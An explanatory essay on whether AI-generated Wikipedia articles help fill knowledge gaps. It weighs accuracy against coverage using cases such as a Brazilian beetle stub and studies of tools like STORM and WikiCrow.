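# Accuracy and coverage when AI writes about neglected subjects

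## How a shared reference work decides what to print

Wikipedia, a free online encyclopedia written by volunteers, is the best-known shared reference work, meaning one that many people compile together and that anyone may read, copy and correct. It covers some subjects at great length and others barely or not at all. A knowledge gap is a subject, group, place or language that it covers far less than comparable ones. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone has been able to try to fill such a gap in seconds by asking an AI system for the missing article. The result usually reads well, but some of it may be wrong, and the errors are hardest to see on subjects that few readers know anything about.

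### An article about a beetle

Some years ago, a user added AI-written passages to the Wikipedia article on *Estola albosignata*, a longhorn beetle from Brazil, citing publications in German and French. The publications were real, but Ellia Lebleu told Maiberg (2024), in *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, that the French one was about a crab and did not mention the beetle. Lebleu helped found WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors who look for AI-written text in Wikipedia and repair or remove it. The group's page lists the German source as off-topic too, and the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, found the case still on that page in October 2026.

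The volunteers did not have to choose between the AI text and having no article on the beetle. They edited its page and kept it, according to Xataka On's *Wikipedia Is Filling Up So Much With AI-Generated Content*, but deleted an article on Leninist historiography because its Russian and Hungarian sources did not exist. The beetle's page also seems to predate the AI text, since Wikipedia's own *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* describes a user adding a paragraph to an article on the species. The page now has three sentences, which give the beetle's family, Breuning's name with the year, and Brazil. The article on a related species, *Estola albosetosa*, has the same three sentences with a different name.

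The alternative to the AI passages was a very short text that nobody had reason to doubt. Whether the longer version was better depends on rules that Wikipedia's editors have developed over two decades.

### Who writes, and what gets an article

By 2023 Wikipedia held more than 61 million articles in 321 active languages, according to *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on automatic writing for Wikipedia. Each language edition has its own editors and rules, so a subject can have a long article in one and none in another. The editors are volunteers who choose what to work on. In the English edition, a more experienced editor has to approve a newcomer's draft before it becomes an article.

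Labour is short across Wikipedia. Reeves and Simperl cite research finding that more than half of its articles never improved in quality. Software makes up for part of the shortage, and did so long before chatbots. Automatic programs produced over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one user generated more than a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition, though their quality is disputed.

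Wikipedia's editors use a test called notability to decide whether a subject may have its own article. A subject normally passes if reliable sources that are independent of it have covered it in some detail. In the guideline's own examples, Robert Sobel's book-length history of IBM counts as coverage of IBM, but a newspaper's passing remark that Bill Clinton played in a high-school jazz band called Three Blind Mice does not count as coverage of the band. The sources may be in any language and need not be online.

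Wikipedia's notability test applies to the subject, regardless of how well the article is written. A subject that nobody outside Wikipedia has written about fails the test even if the article is good. If editors delete a bad AI-generated article on a notable subject, the subject is still notable, and someone can write a good article about it.

Where the sources support only a few sentences, editors usually fold them into an article on a wider subject. By that standard the beetle would probably not have its own page. But under Wikipedia's guideline *Notability (species)*, editors presume that any living species is notable once the relevant international body of taxonomists accepts it. This produces many stubs, which are very short articles that their authors expect others to expand. Some never grow, and the general guideline advises editors to weigh the pros and cons before they create a permanent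 stub.

When an article seems to fail the notability test, editors normally discuss it for about a week. Administrators, who can delete pages, may skip that discussion for pages with blatant signs of unreviewed AI text, such as a leftover chatbot reply, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

All of this governs coverage, meaning how many of the subjects worth describing a reference work includes, and how fully it describes them. A million automatic stubs add many subjects but very little detail. Accuracy is the share of a text's claims that are true. A long article can add to neither coverage nor accuracy. Lebleu's group found an article of more than 2,000 words on Amberlisihar, an Ottoman fortress that never existed, describing its architect, several sieges and a restoration after Russian bombardment.

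The beetle is a harder case because it does exist. Suppose the stub makes three claims, all true, and an AI version makes twenty, of which fifteen are true. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, while the number of true claims rises fivefold. A reader who could pick out the five errors would prefer the longer text, but any other reader has to give every claim a one-in-four chance of being false, including the three that were reliable before.

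### Verifiable and true

Wikipedia's editors hold articles to verifiability, the rule that a reader must be able to find each claim in a published reliable source, rather than trying to measure accuracy directly. The 2024 wording of the policy requires the source to support the claim directly, meaning that the source states the information explicitly and the editor has not inferred it. Whoever adds a claim is responsible for showing that it meets this standard. Under this rule, which the policy once summed up as "verifiability, not truth", even an editor who is certain that something is true may not add it until a reliable source has published it.

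The sentence "Breuning described the beetle in 1940" is true, but it would fail the rule if its footnote cited the French publication about the crab. If a respected catalogue had misprinted the year as 1904, an editor who wrote "1904" and cited the catalogue would satisfy the rule with a false sentence. An entomologist who had watched the beetle feed on a particular tree, but never published the observation, could not add it.

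The misprint is a made-up example, but some editors complain of the same problem in the Wikipedia essay *Verifiability, and truth*. They say false information has entered articles because a reliable source printed it, and they want the standard to require both verifiability and truth. They also concede that the existing rule is useful, because strangers who disagree about the facts have no good way to settle the matter between themselves, but they can all check the same book.

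A failed verification is a claim that cites a real source which does not contain it. Lebleu found this problem in a paragraph about a beetle that cited a publication about a crab. *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* calls the paragraph "misinformation", and it may have been, but the mismatch shows only that the cited source did not support the claims. To find out whether they were true, somebody would have to check other sources. For a famous building that takes minutes. For an obscure insect, the only other sources may be in a specialist library, if they exist, so the truth may stay unknown until somebody looks there.

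Editors may tag a claim of this sort as having failed verification, or delete it. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, pressed for deletion in a 2006 mailing list post headed "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". He was writing about things that people had heard somewhere and added without a source. A false footnote is arguably worse, because an editor may question a sentence with no footnote, but a correctly formatted reference to a real journal makes it look as though someone has already checked the claim.

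Under the policy on access to sources, editors may not reject a source because it is expensive, hard to reach, or in a foreign language. Without that allowance, many neglected subjects could have no article at all. But fewer people can check such sources. As Lebleu pointed out about the beetle, most readers and editors of the English edition would not notice that a French article was about something else.

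Wiki Education, an American organisation that brings students and academics into Wikipedia, has seen a lot of text like this. Its review of 2025, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, reported that only 7% of the articles its detection software had flagged as AI-written cited invented sources, while more than two-thirds contained at least one claim that failed verification. The second figure is a share of articles, so it does not show what share of the claims were false.

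To apply the rule, Wiki Education's staff take flagged text out of the live encyclopedia and ask the person who added it to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises, according to the organisation's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). If the person can do that, the text is allowable. Staff followed this procedure in the first half of 2026, though in March the English edition's editors barred new text from chatbots, with exceptions for translation and light copyediting.

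### Where the sentences come from

A program can cite a real journal and be wrong about what is in it because of how it produces text. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that this word would have had a higher probability. This happens an enormous number of times. To write, the model does the same calculation on a user's request, picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

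The model does not consult a source at any point in that loop. Facts that recur on thousands of pages strongly shape its internal numbers, and it will usually reproduce them correctly. A three-sentence article about a Brazilian longhorn beetle barely affects those numbers, but the thousands of articles about other beetles affect them enough for the model to imitate how such articles are written. It can therefore produce a smooth paragraph that would suit most longhorn beetles but may or may not be accurate for this one. When a model makes up a statement or a source and presents it as fact, this is usually called hallucination.

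A citation is also just text with a typical form, so a model can make one up. The Signpost's *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited* (2026), an opinion piece in the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors run, gives examples of references unrelated to the pages that cite them. The chloroplast paper was cited in the list of Chicago's tallest buildings, and a study of rat livers, number 9 in the medical database PubMed, was cited in a list of Disney television films. PubMed numbers its papers in sequence, so a low number that a model has made up will probably belong to a real paper. That would explain how an invented reference can lead to a real paper on another subject, though nobody has shown that the beetle's footnotes arose in this way.

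Today's chatbots can search the web and read pages before they answer, which has helped. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wales told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models hallucinate less, but that the problem remained "very, very bad". *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Wiki Education's summary of a panel discussion, reports its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, as saying that current models can supply accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to link a particular claim to a particular source. Neither remark is a measurement, and Ross's experience comes largely from student coursework. But if Ross is right, AI text can become much more accurate without becoming much more verifiable, and editors who judge it by its footnotes will keep rejecting true sentences.

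### Better than what?

People who argue about whether an AI article is "better than no article" have at least three alternatives in mind, and the answer for the beetle depends on which one they mean.

One comparison is with a blank page, which teaches the reader nothing but doesn't mislead them either. Any true sentence is then a gain and any false one a loss, and the net result depends on how many there are of each and what the reader does with them. Wales's 2006 remark belongs to this comparison. But if the beetle already had a stub, the alternative was that stub, which is harder to improve on because it already contains the safest facts. The AI passages could then be justified only by what they added, and nobody could verify the additions from the sources the passages cited.

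Without the article, a reader might also ask a chatbot, as many people now do first. If the article is itself chatbot output, it may add little to what the chatbot would have told them. That weakens the case for printing it, but it also weakens one objection, that the article would expose readers to errors, since they may meet similar errors without Wikipedia.

The chatbot's answer goes to one person, who may know to be wary of it, while the article goes to everyone under Wikipedia's name. The article also keeps the errors of the model that wrote it until an editor corrects them, even as readers gain access to better models. But anyone can correct an article, and the correction serves every later reader. Wiki Education's panel heard that chatbots quickly take up new Wikipedia edits, even from obscure articles, so a mistake in the beetle article could reappear in a chatbot's answer.

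The last alternative is an article that a person might write later. It would presumably draw on sources that someone had read, and the AI version looks poor beside it. An entomologist may expand the beetle's stub next year, but there is a serious chance that no one ever will, since more than half of all articles show no improvement over their lifetime. In that case, the AI text should be compared only with the stub and the chatbot. Otherwise, it matters whether the AI text would help or discourage the person who might expand the stub, and whether they would start by checking the footnotes.

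## Which subjects are missing, and why

Nobody has a list of everything an encyclopedia should contain, so researchers can't count the missing articles. Instead, they take two groups that seem alike, such as male and female professors or cities and villages, and check whether Wikipedia's editors have written more often, or at greater length, about one than the other. The results depend heavily on which groups they compare. For women's biographies, choosing different groups can shrink the measured gap to a fraction of its size or even reverse it.

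### Readers, contributors and content

In *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020), Redi, Gerlach and colleagues sorted the gaps that researchers and volunteers had reported up to then, drawing on more than 250 references. They worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. They use "knowledge gap" for any disparity in what the site covers or in which groups read and edit it, and divide the gaps into those of readers, contributors and content.

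Reader gaps are differences in who uses Wikipedia and how much. Roughly 75% of readers were men. Contributor gaps are differences in who edits it and how much. Only 14% of editors identify as women, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). Content gaps are differences in how well Wikipedia covers its subjects. Redi and colleagues list gaps by gender, period, geography, language, socioeconomic status, sexual orientation and cultural background, plus a gap in the topics that editors think every edition should have. They also include gaps in how usable the content is, such as articles that most adults find too hard to read and articles without pictures, which made up about half of the total.

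An AI-written article changes content directly and affects readers and editors only indirectly, through the new readers it attracts, some of whom become editors and add more content. Redi and colleagues warn that there is little evidence about what causes the gaps. They also point out that nobody has settled what share of biographies would have to be about women for the gender gap to count as closed.

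### Women's biographies

On 20 June 2026, 20.38% of the 2,135,812 biographies in the English Wikipedia were about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write women's biographies. The share was 15.5% when the project began in 2015, according to Smith's *Celebrating a Milestone*. Such counts usually rely on Wikidata, a shared database that records facts about the subjects of Wikipedia's articles, including their sex or gender. The method is simple, but Redi and colleagues note that it misses articles that are not about a person, such as those on women's health.

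Many other reference works have a lower share of women. Martel and Villeneuve's *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources* examines 80 biographical dictionaries, encyclopedias and databases with at least 1,000 entries each. In June 2024 women had about 14% of the entries, and in more than half of the works they had 10% or less. For most of the works the study could cover only the entries that Wikidata links to, so many of these figures are estimates.

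| Reference work | Women's share of biographies, June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Dictionary of New Zealand Biography | 27% |
| Canadian Encyclopedia | 21% |
| English Wikipedia | 20% |
| Encyclopædia Britannica | 11% |
| Dictionary of Canadian Biography | 6% |
| Dizionario biografico degli Italiani | 4% |
| Biographical Directory of the United States Congress | 3% |

The last row shows why 50% is a poor benchmark. A complete directory of Congress has to list mostly men, because Congress was mostly men for most of its history. An encyclopedia has more freedom in whom it includes, but it also describes a past in which few women could hold the positions that got people written about.

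Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, tried to estimate a more realistic target for women's share of biographies. Wikipedia's editors keep lists of the subjects they consider most important, and Koren counted the women on each. Women made up 8.2% of the 110 people on a list of 1,000 subjects, 10.2% of the 1,955 people on a list of 10,000, and 16.8% of the 14,645 people on a list of 50,000. A list of all 117 billion people who have ever lived would be about half women. Koren guessed the shares for sizes in between and arrived at a little over 25% for an encyclopedia the size of the English Wikipedia.

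Koren calls this estimate "rather pseudo-scientific". More careful arithmetic wouldn't remove another problem, which is that the lists come from Wikipedia's own editors and may share the slant the estimate is meant to measure. Still, the choice of target matters in practice, because the English edition would need roughly 130,000 more biographies of women to reach 25% and about 1.3 million more to reach 50%.

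Comparing men and women in the same job avoids some of this difficulty. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study by David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar of all 5,825 tenured and tenure-track biology professors at leading American research universities. The women were significantly less likely than the men to have a biography until 2018, but by 2022 the difference had reversed. In 2024, 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had one, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have* (2026). Men still had more biographies in total, about 278 against 197, because most of the professors were men.

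Bayer and Czarking0 also review a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, which found a similar advantage for women in science and engineering but no difference in other fields. But professors are a small and unusually well-documented group, so neither study shows that the gap has closed for women in general.

### Places and events

In November 2020, gunmen attacked Kabul University, and within twelve hours there was a separate shooting in the centre of Vienna. The Kabul attack killed more people, but by 2022 Wikipedia had articles on the Vienna attack in 35 languages and on the Kabul attack in 26. The English article on Vienna had also drawn far more readers and edits than the one on Kabul.

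Ruprechter, Burghardt and Helic (2023), in *Poor attention*, open with this pair and then test whether it is typical. They searched Wikidata for events between 2016 and 2020 that had a date and a country, and found 17,490 articles about them in the English, Spanish, German and Italian editions. Of the 7,921 articles in English, 67.9% were about events in high-income countries, which hold roughly a sixth of the world's people, and 2.1% were about events in low-income countries. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 30.3%. These shares don't prove neglect by themselves, since more than half of the English articles were about sport and rich countries host more tournaments.

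Within countries, rural places are covered less well than cities. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Not at Home on the Range*, matched 218,709 English Wikipedia articles about places in the United States to their counties, then compared the grades that Wikipedia's editors had given the articles by how urban each county was. Rural places had more low-grade articles, even after they adjusted for income, education and similar factors. Editors who concentrated on the local area had written over 37% of the text about urban places but less than 5% of the text about very rural ones. Bots and mass-editing tools had produced over 23% of the text about rural places, against 4.5% for urban ones.

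The same researchers found a similar divide in OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers draw and label. Rural buildings and roads had fewer labels, such as whether a building is a hospital or a bar. They found lower quality in rural China too. Their figures are more than ten years old, and editors may have improved many of these articles since.

### Languages

By December 2025 Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in 342 languages, about 7 million of them in English, according to *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). The second-largest edition is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. It had 6.1 million articles at the start of 2025 but has few active users. A program written by the linguist Sverker Johansson generates most of its growth. Machine translation can also add many articles to a small edition. The number of articles in an edition is therefore a bad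 guide to how much its readers can learn from it.

Page views are harder to inflate with stubs. Essfors and Baumann (2026), in *WikiLingDiv*, collected views by country for 340 editions from 2015 to 2024. English received almost half of them, and the ten most-read editions 88.61%. This is often because people read in a second language. In Kazakhstan, 66% of views went to the Russian edition and 25% to the Kazakh one. Essfors and Baumann could not exclude bots, but Seets and colleagues did, and also found that English received about half of views.

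The language gap still has no agreed measure, unlike the gap in women's biographies. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes monthly data on content gaps by gender, time and geography, but Meta-Wiki's page *Knowledge Gaps Index/Measurement/Content* lists language as "in progress". A 2025 research report from the Foundation describes the project to develop such measures as concluded. Comparing language editions is hard partly because they needn't all contain the same things. A Cebuano edition with every article in the English one would still lack many subjects that matter in the Philippines.

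### Why nobody has written them

The simplest explanation is a shortage of editors. About 600,000 accounts edit Wikipedia at least once each month, and 45% of them work on the English edition, which leaves around 330,000 for the other 341 editions. Volunteers also tend to write about places they know. A rural county may have as many towns and rivers as an urban one but only a few people who might write about them.

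A general recruitment drive might not fix this, judging by OpenStreetMap. Thebault-Spieker, Hecht and Terveen, in *Geographic Biases are ‘Born, not Made’*, followed 23,329 people who contributed to the US map up to 2014. Most concentrated on urban and wealthier areas from the beginning and kept doing so. The few who concentrated on rural or poor areas tended to leave sooner. Recruits like the existing volunteers would mostly add more about cities. Women in Red, by contrast, recruits people to fill a particular gap. Its members wrote 78 of the 163 biographies of women biology professors that editors have created since 2015. This is the best evidence here that a lack of volunteers can cause a gap and that organising them can close it.

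The verifiability rule also limits editors to summarising what others have published, and publishers neglect some subjects too. According to *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026), German news outlets gave 44% of countries in the Global North more landslide coverage than expected from a disaster database, but only 3% of those in the Global South. With another measure of landslides, the figures were 31% and 13%. Most countries in the Global South got about as much coverage as expected, so the skew came largely from extra attention to the North. An editor relying on these reports would have more material on a European landslide than on a comparable one in Asia or Africa. Where people pass on knowledge by word of mouth, editors may have nothing to cite, and Redi and colleagues describe the treatment of oral knowledge under Wikipedia's rules as an open question.

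Wikipedia's notability rules then make a shortage of coverage a reason for having no article. The physicist Donna Strickland had no page before winning the Nobel Prize in 2018, according to ThePrint's *Wikipedia’s gender gap is reversing*. Even when someone writes the article, other editors may try to remove it. Fortune's *Women's Wikipedia pages are more likely than men's to be nominated* (2021) reports Francesca Tripodi's finding that women's pages were more likely than men's to be nominated for deletion.

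The evidence is mixed on whether editors hold women to a higher standard or the rule simply reflects how little others have written about them. Redi and colleagues cite studies in which the women who had biographies were better known than the men, judging by signals such as Google searches, which suggests a higher bar for women. Among the biology professors, the women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men, which suggests a lower one. In the German survey, the number of papers or awards did not predict whether a professor had a page. Press coverage helped slightly, as expected under a rule based on coverage, but so did networking and activity on social media, so some professors may lack a page simply because no editor has heard of them.

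Another possible cause is low interest from readers. After adjusting for the number of deaths, crashes of North American airlines' planes drew about 50 times as much attention from readers of the English Wikipedia as crashes of African airlines' planes, according to *Dynamics and biases of online attention*. Editors seem to respond to audience size. After China blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia in October 2005, contributions from editors who weren't blocked fell by 42.8%, according to a study that Redi and colleagues cite.

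Reader interest can't be the whole explanation, though. Ruprechter and colleagues found that articles about events in richer countries were more likely to get any readers in the first week, but among the articles that did find readers, those about poorer countries tended to get more. They think this is because only the most serious events in poor countries get an article. If so, some of the missing events would probably find readers too if somebody wrote about them. Gaps can also change what people read. A Kazakh speaker who finds the Kazakh edition thin may turn to the Russian one, which makes it look as if nobody wants the Kazakh edition.

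Finally, readers are unlikely to find an article unless other articles link to it. Burke's *Can Wikipedia Fix Its Information Inequality Problem?* describes research by Kai Zhu of McGill University, who analysed 46,000 articles that students had edited as coursework. A link from a popular article could raise the readership of a less popular one by as much as 22%. Women appear less often in these networks of links, so pages about them get less of this traffic. Some readers go on to edit, so poorly linked pages probably get fewer contributors too. This explains why existing articles stay short better than it explains why others don't exist.

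### Gaps with sources and gaps without

For anyone thinking of using AI to fill a gap, these causes are of two kinds. When editors are scarce, readers uninterested or links missing, an article may be absent even though libraries hold plenty about its subject. AI can help fill these gaps by saving people time. When little reliable material has been published, saving time doesn't help, because there is too little to summarise.

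The historian Michelle Moravec pointed Smithsonian Magazine to a neglected source, nineteenth-century collections of short biographies of prominent men and women. Suppose a library has scanned two of these collections, and both include a woman who ran a school in the 1840s, one in a four-page sketch and the other in a paragraph. An editor could give a language model the scans and ask for a short article, with the supporting passage quoted beneath each sentence. The scans would contain the woman's dates, the name of the school and the names of her pupils, so the model would only need to condense them. It could still make a mistake, perhaps by giving the year she married as the year the school opened, but anyone checking the draft could quickly catch that by comparing each sentence with its passage. The old books might be wrong or too flattering, but an editor who wrote the article by hand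 would face the same risk.

If no newspaper or historian has ever written about a hamlet in a rural American county, a writer may have only the census, which gives its population and number of households, and a map, which gives its location and the nearest river. That is enough for about three sentences, which is roughly what bots wrote about many rural places. Johnson and colleagues remark that rural areas often "look the same" to software that relies on such articles.

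If someone asks a language model for 500 words on a hamlet with only about 50 words of published information, the model will probably fill in the rest by imitating articles about other small places. It might write that a railway arrived, a post office opened in the 1880s and the grain elevator closed a century later. Some of this may well be true, because hamlets in the same region have similar histories, but nobody could tell which parts without a source to check them against. A more capable model that searched the web and was careful about its sources would stop after three sentences, leaving the hamlet with the stub it already had. Before anyone could write a full article, someone would have to interview the residents or go through the county's records, and publish what they found.

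Many gaps fall between the schoolteacher and the hamlet because sources exist but a chatbot cannot reach them. If the only history of the hamlet were a typescript in the county library, an editor could drive there and write a good article, but a chatbot would have to guess. The beetle is probably such a case. The quality of an AI-written article therefore depends on whether the model has the source's text when it writes. An editor can sometimes supply that text by scanning a few pages.

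None of the counts of missing articles shows how many of the subjects have sources and how many lack them. The missing biology professors probably had sources, since volunteers reversed the gap within a few years by writing up careers that universities and journals had already documented. If Koren's 25% target is roughly right, it suggests the same for perhaps 130,000 women. For villages, and for events in poor countries, the lack of sources is likely to matter more. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that articles about poorer countries had fewer local editors and fewer local sources. If that pattern is general, a language model will also have the least source material on many of the subjects that Wikipedia covers least.

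## How missing articles are generated, and where errors enter

Programs have written Wikipedia articles since 2002. Some work from a database, some search for publications first, and a chatbot may have only the title to work from. Each method has its own typical mistakes.

An imaginary river, the Velna in northern Albania, illustrates the difference. It has no Wikipedia article, but a geographic database holds six facts about it: it is a river, it lies in Albania, it is 32 kilometres long, its source is 1,240 metres above sea level, it drains 96 square kilometres, and it flows into the Drin. Only the length is wrong. The Velna is 23 kilometres long, but whoever entered the figure swapped the digits. The correct length appears in a government survey of the region's rivers, the only publication that describes the Velna in any detail.

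### Filling in fixed sentences

Wikipedia's first bot, or automatic editing program, wrote articles from US census results. Its maker, Derek Ramsey, was a software engineer just out of college who liked projects that anyone could edit. He told the Concord Monitor (2021) that he asked himself what he knew enough about to write on, and came up with "Not much – but I know where I live". According to New Hampshire Public Radio, he then looked for public databases, such as the census, and wrote code to load their contents into articles.

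As with a form letter, the programmer writes the sentences once, with gaps for the name, county, population and so on, and the program fills the gaps from each row of a table. Ramsey's bot started the vast majority of the English edition's articles on American towns, cities and counties, many of them too small for any major printed encyclopedia.

Editors disagreed about whether this was welcome. In an archived discussion on Wikipedia's page about bots, one contributor presumed that Ramsey's articles were the problem behind a set of proposed rules. But the discussion also lists benefits, including a ready-made layout for later writers, and cites the article on Newton, Massachusetts, as one that people had expanded.

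Sverker Johansson's program Lsjbot used the same approach on a far larger scale, mostly for living things and for geographical features such as rivers and mountains. In 2014 it was producing about 10,000 articles a day, and by January 2019 it had written 9.5 million, about two-thirds of them in Cebuano. Johansson has defended it as a way to correct for the interests of the young white men who, in his view, write most of Wikipedia. It no longer creates articles in Swedish, where he says opinions shifted, or in Waray, another Philippine language, whose editors disagreed about whether they wanted them. Bots also wrote much of the Serbo-Croatian, Vietnamese and Egyptian Arabic editions, and their text can end up in the training data of language models.

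For the Velna, a bot of this kind would write something like: "The Velna is a river in Albania. It is 32 kilometres long, rises at 1,240 metres and drains an area of 96 square kilometres. It flows into the Drin." Only the length is wrong, and even that is verifiable if editors accept the database as a reliable source.

The bot can't invent a fact, because the programmer wrote every sentence in advance. But it copies any mistake in the database, and the programmer can add more by misreading a column. Treating miles as kilometres, for instance, would put an error in every river article, though the same program could easily correct them all. A subtler problem arises when the database lists one river under two spellings, because the bot will then write two articles about it.

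Templates can produce longer texts too. One study in Reeves and Simperl's review used them to write Hindi articles of at least 500 words about scientists. But Reeves and Simperl point out that people must write new templates for each language and kind of subject, and that these systems do badly on cases their rules don't cover.

### Two drafts from the same facts

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a statement with three parts, such as "Velna – flows into – Drin". Wikidata is one example. A rule-based program can turn these statements into text more flexibly than a form letter can. In one design, the program looks for a rule that matches the combination of facts it is given, such as a river's length and its mouth. If no rule matches, it splits the facts into smaller groups and tries again. As a last resort, it prints the three parts of a statement in a row, producing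 text like "Velna drainage basin 96 square kilometres".

A language model writes more smoothly than a rule-based program but might add things that aren't in its input. *Combler les lacunes de Wikipédia*, by Mille, Pronesti and colleagues, describes a tool that uses each to check the other. They built it to help fill Wikipedia's gaps on under-represented groups, such as women, and in languages with few resources. The user picks facts about a subject from Wikidata or from DBpedia, a similar database. The tool then writes two drafts from those facts, one with rules and one with a language model restricted to the same input. The user compares the drafts, edits the result and uploads it. The tool works in English, French and Irish.

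For the Velna, the rule-based draft would read much like the bot's article. The language model might write, "The Velna is a 32-kilometre mountain river that winds through the Albanian Alps before joining the Drin." That is a better sentence, but the database contains nothing about winding or the Alps. A user who had the plain draft beside it would spot both additions in a few seconds and see that the drainage area was missing.

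Comparing the drafts cannot reveal the wrong length, because both come from the same six facts and both give 32 kilometres. The comparison also doesn't supply footnotes. Reeves and Simperl cite research finding that only about 10% of Wikidata entries link to outside sources, so an editor would often have to look for a source before publishing. That search might turn up the survey, which gives the correct length.

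Some systems use rules to produce a correct but stiff text, then use a language model to paraphrase it. Readers see only the paraphrase, so the rules no longer protect them from errors unless someone compares the paraphrase with the original.

### Searching before writing

Six facts are too few for a full article. To write one, a program has to find publications, decide what matters in them and summarise them with citations. In 2022, Angela Fan and Claire Gardent built a system that did part of this for women's biographies. It found its own sources and wrote the article section by section, but it needed a ready-made outline, according to *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

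Shao and colleagues at Stanford University designed STORM to start from a title alone. It first collects the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related topics. A language model uses these to propose several points of view from which to research the subject. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, for example, an event planner's point of view would lead to questions about transport and budgets.

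The model then plays both parts in a series of interviews. It asks a question as a writer with one of these points of view, then answers as an expert, using web search results after a filter has removed sites that Wikipedia's guidelines would treat as unreliable. Each new question builds on the previous answer, for up to five rounds. After the interviews, the model drafts an outline from memory and revises it using what it found. It writes each section from the documents that best match the headings, adds citations, cuts repetition and puts a summary at the top.

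With the interviews, STORM collected about 100 different sources per article, compared with about 40 when the model had to list all its questions in advance.

Shao and colleagues tested STORM on 100 subjects. A second language model judged that the cited sources supported about 85% of the sentences. Most of the failures came from loose paraphrase or unjustified inference rather than invented material. Ten experienced Wikipedia editors read articles on 20 of the subjects, comparing STORM with a simpler system that searched once for the subject and again for each section heading. They rated STORM's articles as better organised but no more verifiable (3.80 out of 7, against 3.85).

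Many of the lower marks went to articles that connected unrelated facts. Seven of the ten editors also found the tone emotional or not neutral, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the web pages STORM used. All ten still said STORM would help them prepare to write an article. It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so a version built on newer models would probably make fewer paraphrasing errors.

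A system like STORM might do better than the database on the Velna's length. If its search found the government survey, it would write 23 kilometres and cite the right document. Errors would start with the outline, which might include sections on history, wildlife and the local economy because articles on other rivers have them, though the survey covers none of these. If the search also returned a newspaper report of a flood on the Drin, the system could write under "History" that the flood had devastated villages along the Velna, and cite the newspaper. The flood and the report are both real, but the report never mentions the Velna, so the citation fails verification. The error is hard to notice because the source is about the right region and the right kind of event.

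*Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (2025) describes a later system that reduces one of these risks by sorting the facts it has found into a hierarchy and basing the outline on it. A river with no recorded history would then presumably get no history section. The system adds citations after the text is finished, by splitting it into sentences and having a language model match each one with the most relevant facts. But the most relevant fact may not support the sentence. If the text included the flood sentence, the model would probably match it with the newspaper report.

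FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built a more specialised system, WikiCrow, which writes only about human genes. It relies on PaperQA2, a program that answers questions using scientific papers. PaperQA2 searches by keyword, splits the papers it finds into passages and ranks them. A language model then summarises the best 30 or so and scores their relevance, which filters out unhelpful passages before another model writes the answer. If PaperQA2 finds too little, it can change the search terms or follow citations to other papers. WikiCrow uses it to write separate sections on a gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, then adds an overview. An article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

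Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, compared 240 of these articles with Wikipedia's articles on the same genes. They drew 375 statements from the two sets and gave them to experts who did not know which set each came from. After setting aside 35 statements, they reported these results:

| Experts' judgement | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
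|---|---|---|
| Cited, and the source supports the statement | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited, but the source does not support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

The middle row does not give the share of false statements. Of WikiCrow's 23 unsupported statements, 10 were probably supported by another source in the same article, so only the footnote was wrong or too broad. Another 12 contradicted the sources, went beyond them or had no support in any. Wikipedia had 26 of these more serious errors.

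This is the best result any of these systems has achieved against human writing, and it came from models now more than two years old. It is weaker evidence about missing articles. FutureHouse was testing its own system, and it left out every gene whose Wikipedia article was a stub so that each comparison would be with a developed article. Those genes may also have fewer papers about them. It therefore matters a great deal what a system does when it finds almost nothing, and PaperQA2 can decline to answer. On a test of 248 questions about obscure findings, some deliberately unanswerable, it reported about 22% of the time that it had insufficient information. If a system with that option found only one survey of Albanian rivers, it could stop after a paragraph.

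### Writing from memory

Asking a chatbot for the article is the easiest method. If the chatbot searches the web first, it works roughly like the systems above, and the result depends on which pages it opens. Without a search, it can use only what it learned in training.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, evaluated articles that models wrote this way. They asked a model for an encyclopedia article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, with links to related subjects, then asked for an article on each linked subject, and so on. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote about a million articles, and two other models wrote about 120,000 each. They published their prompts, articles and results, whereas xAI has not disclosed how it makes Grokipedia, its AI-written encyclopedia.

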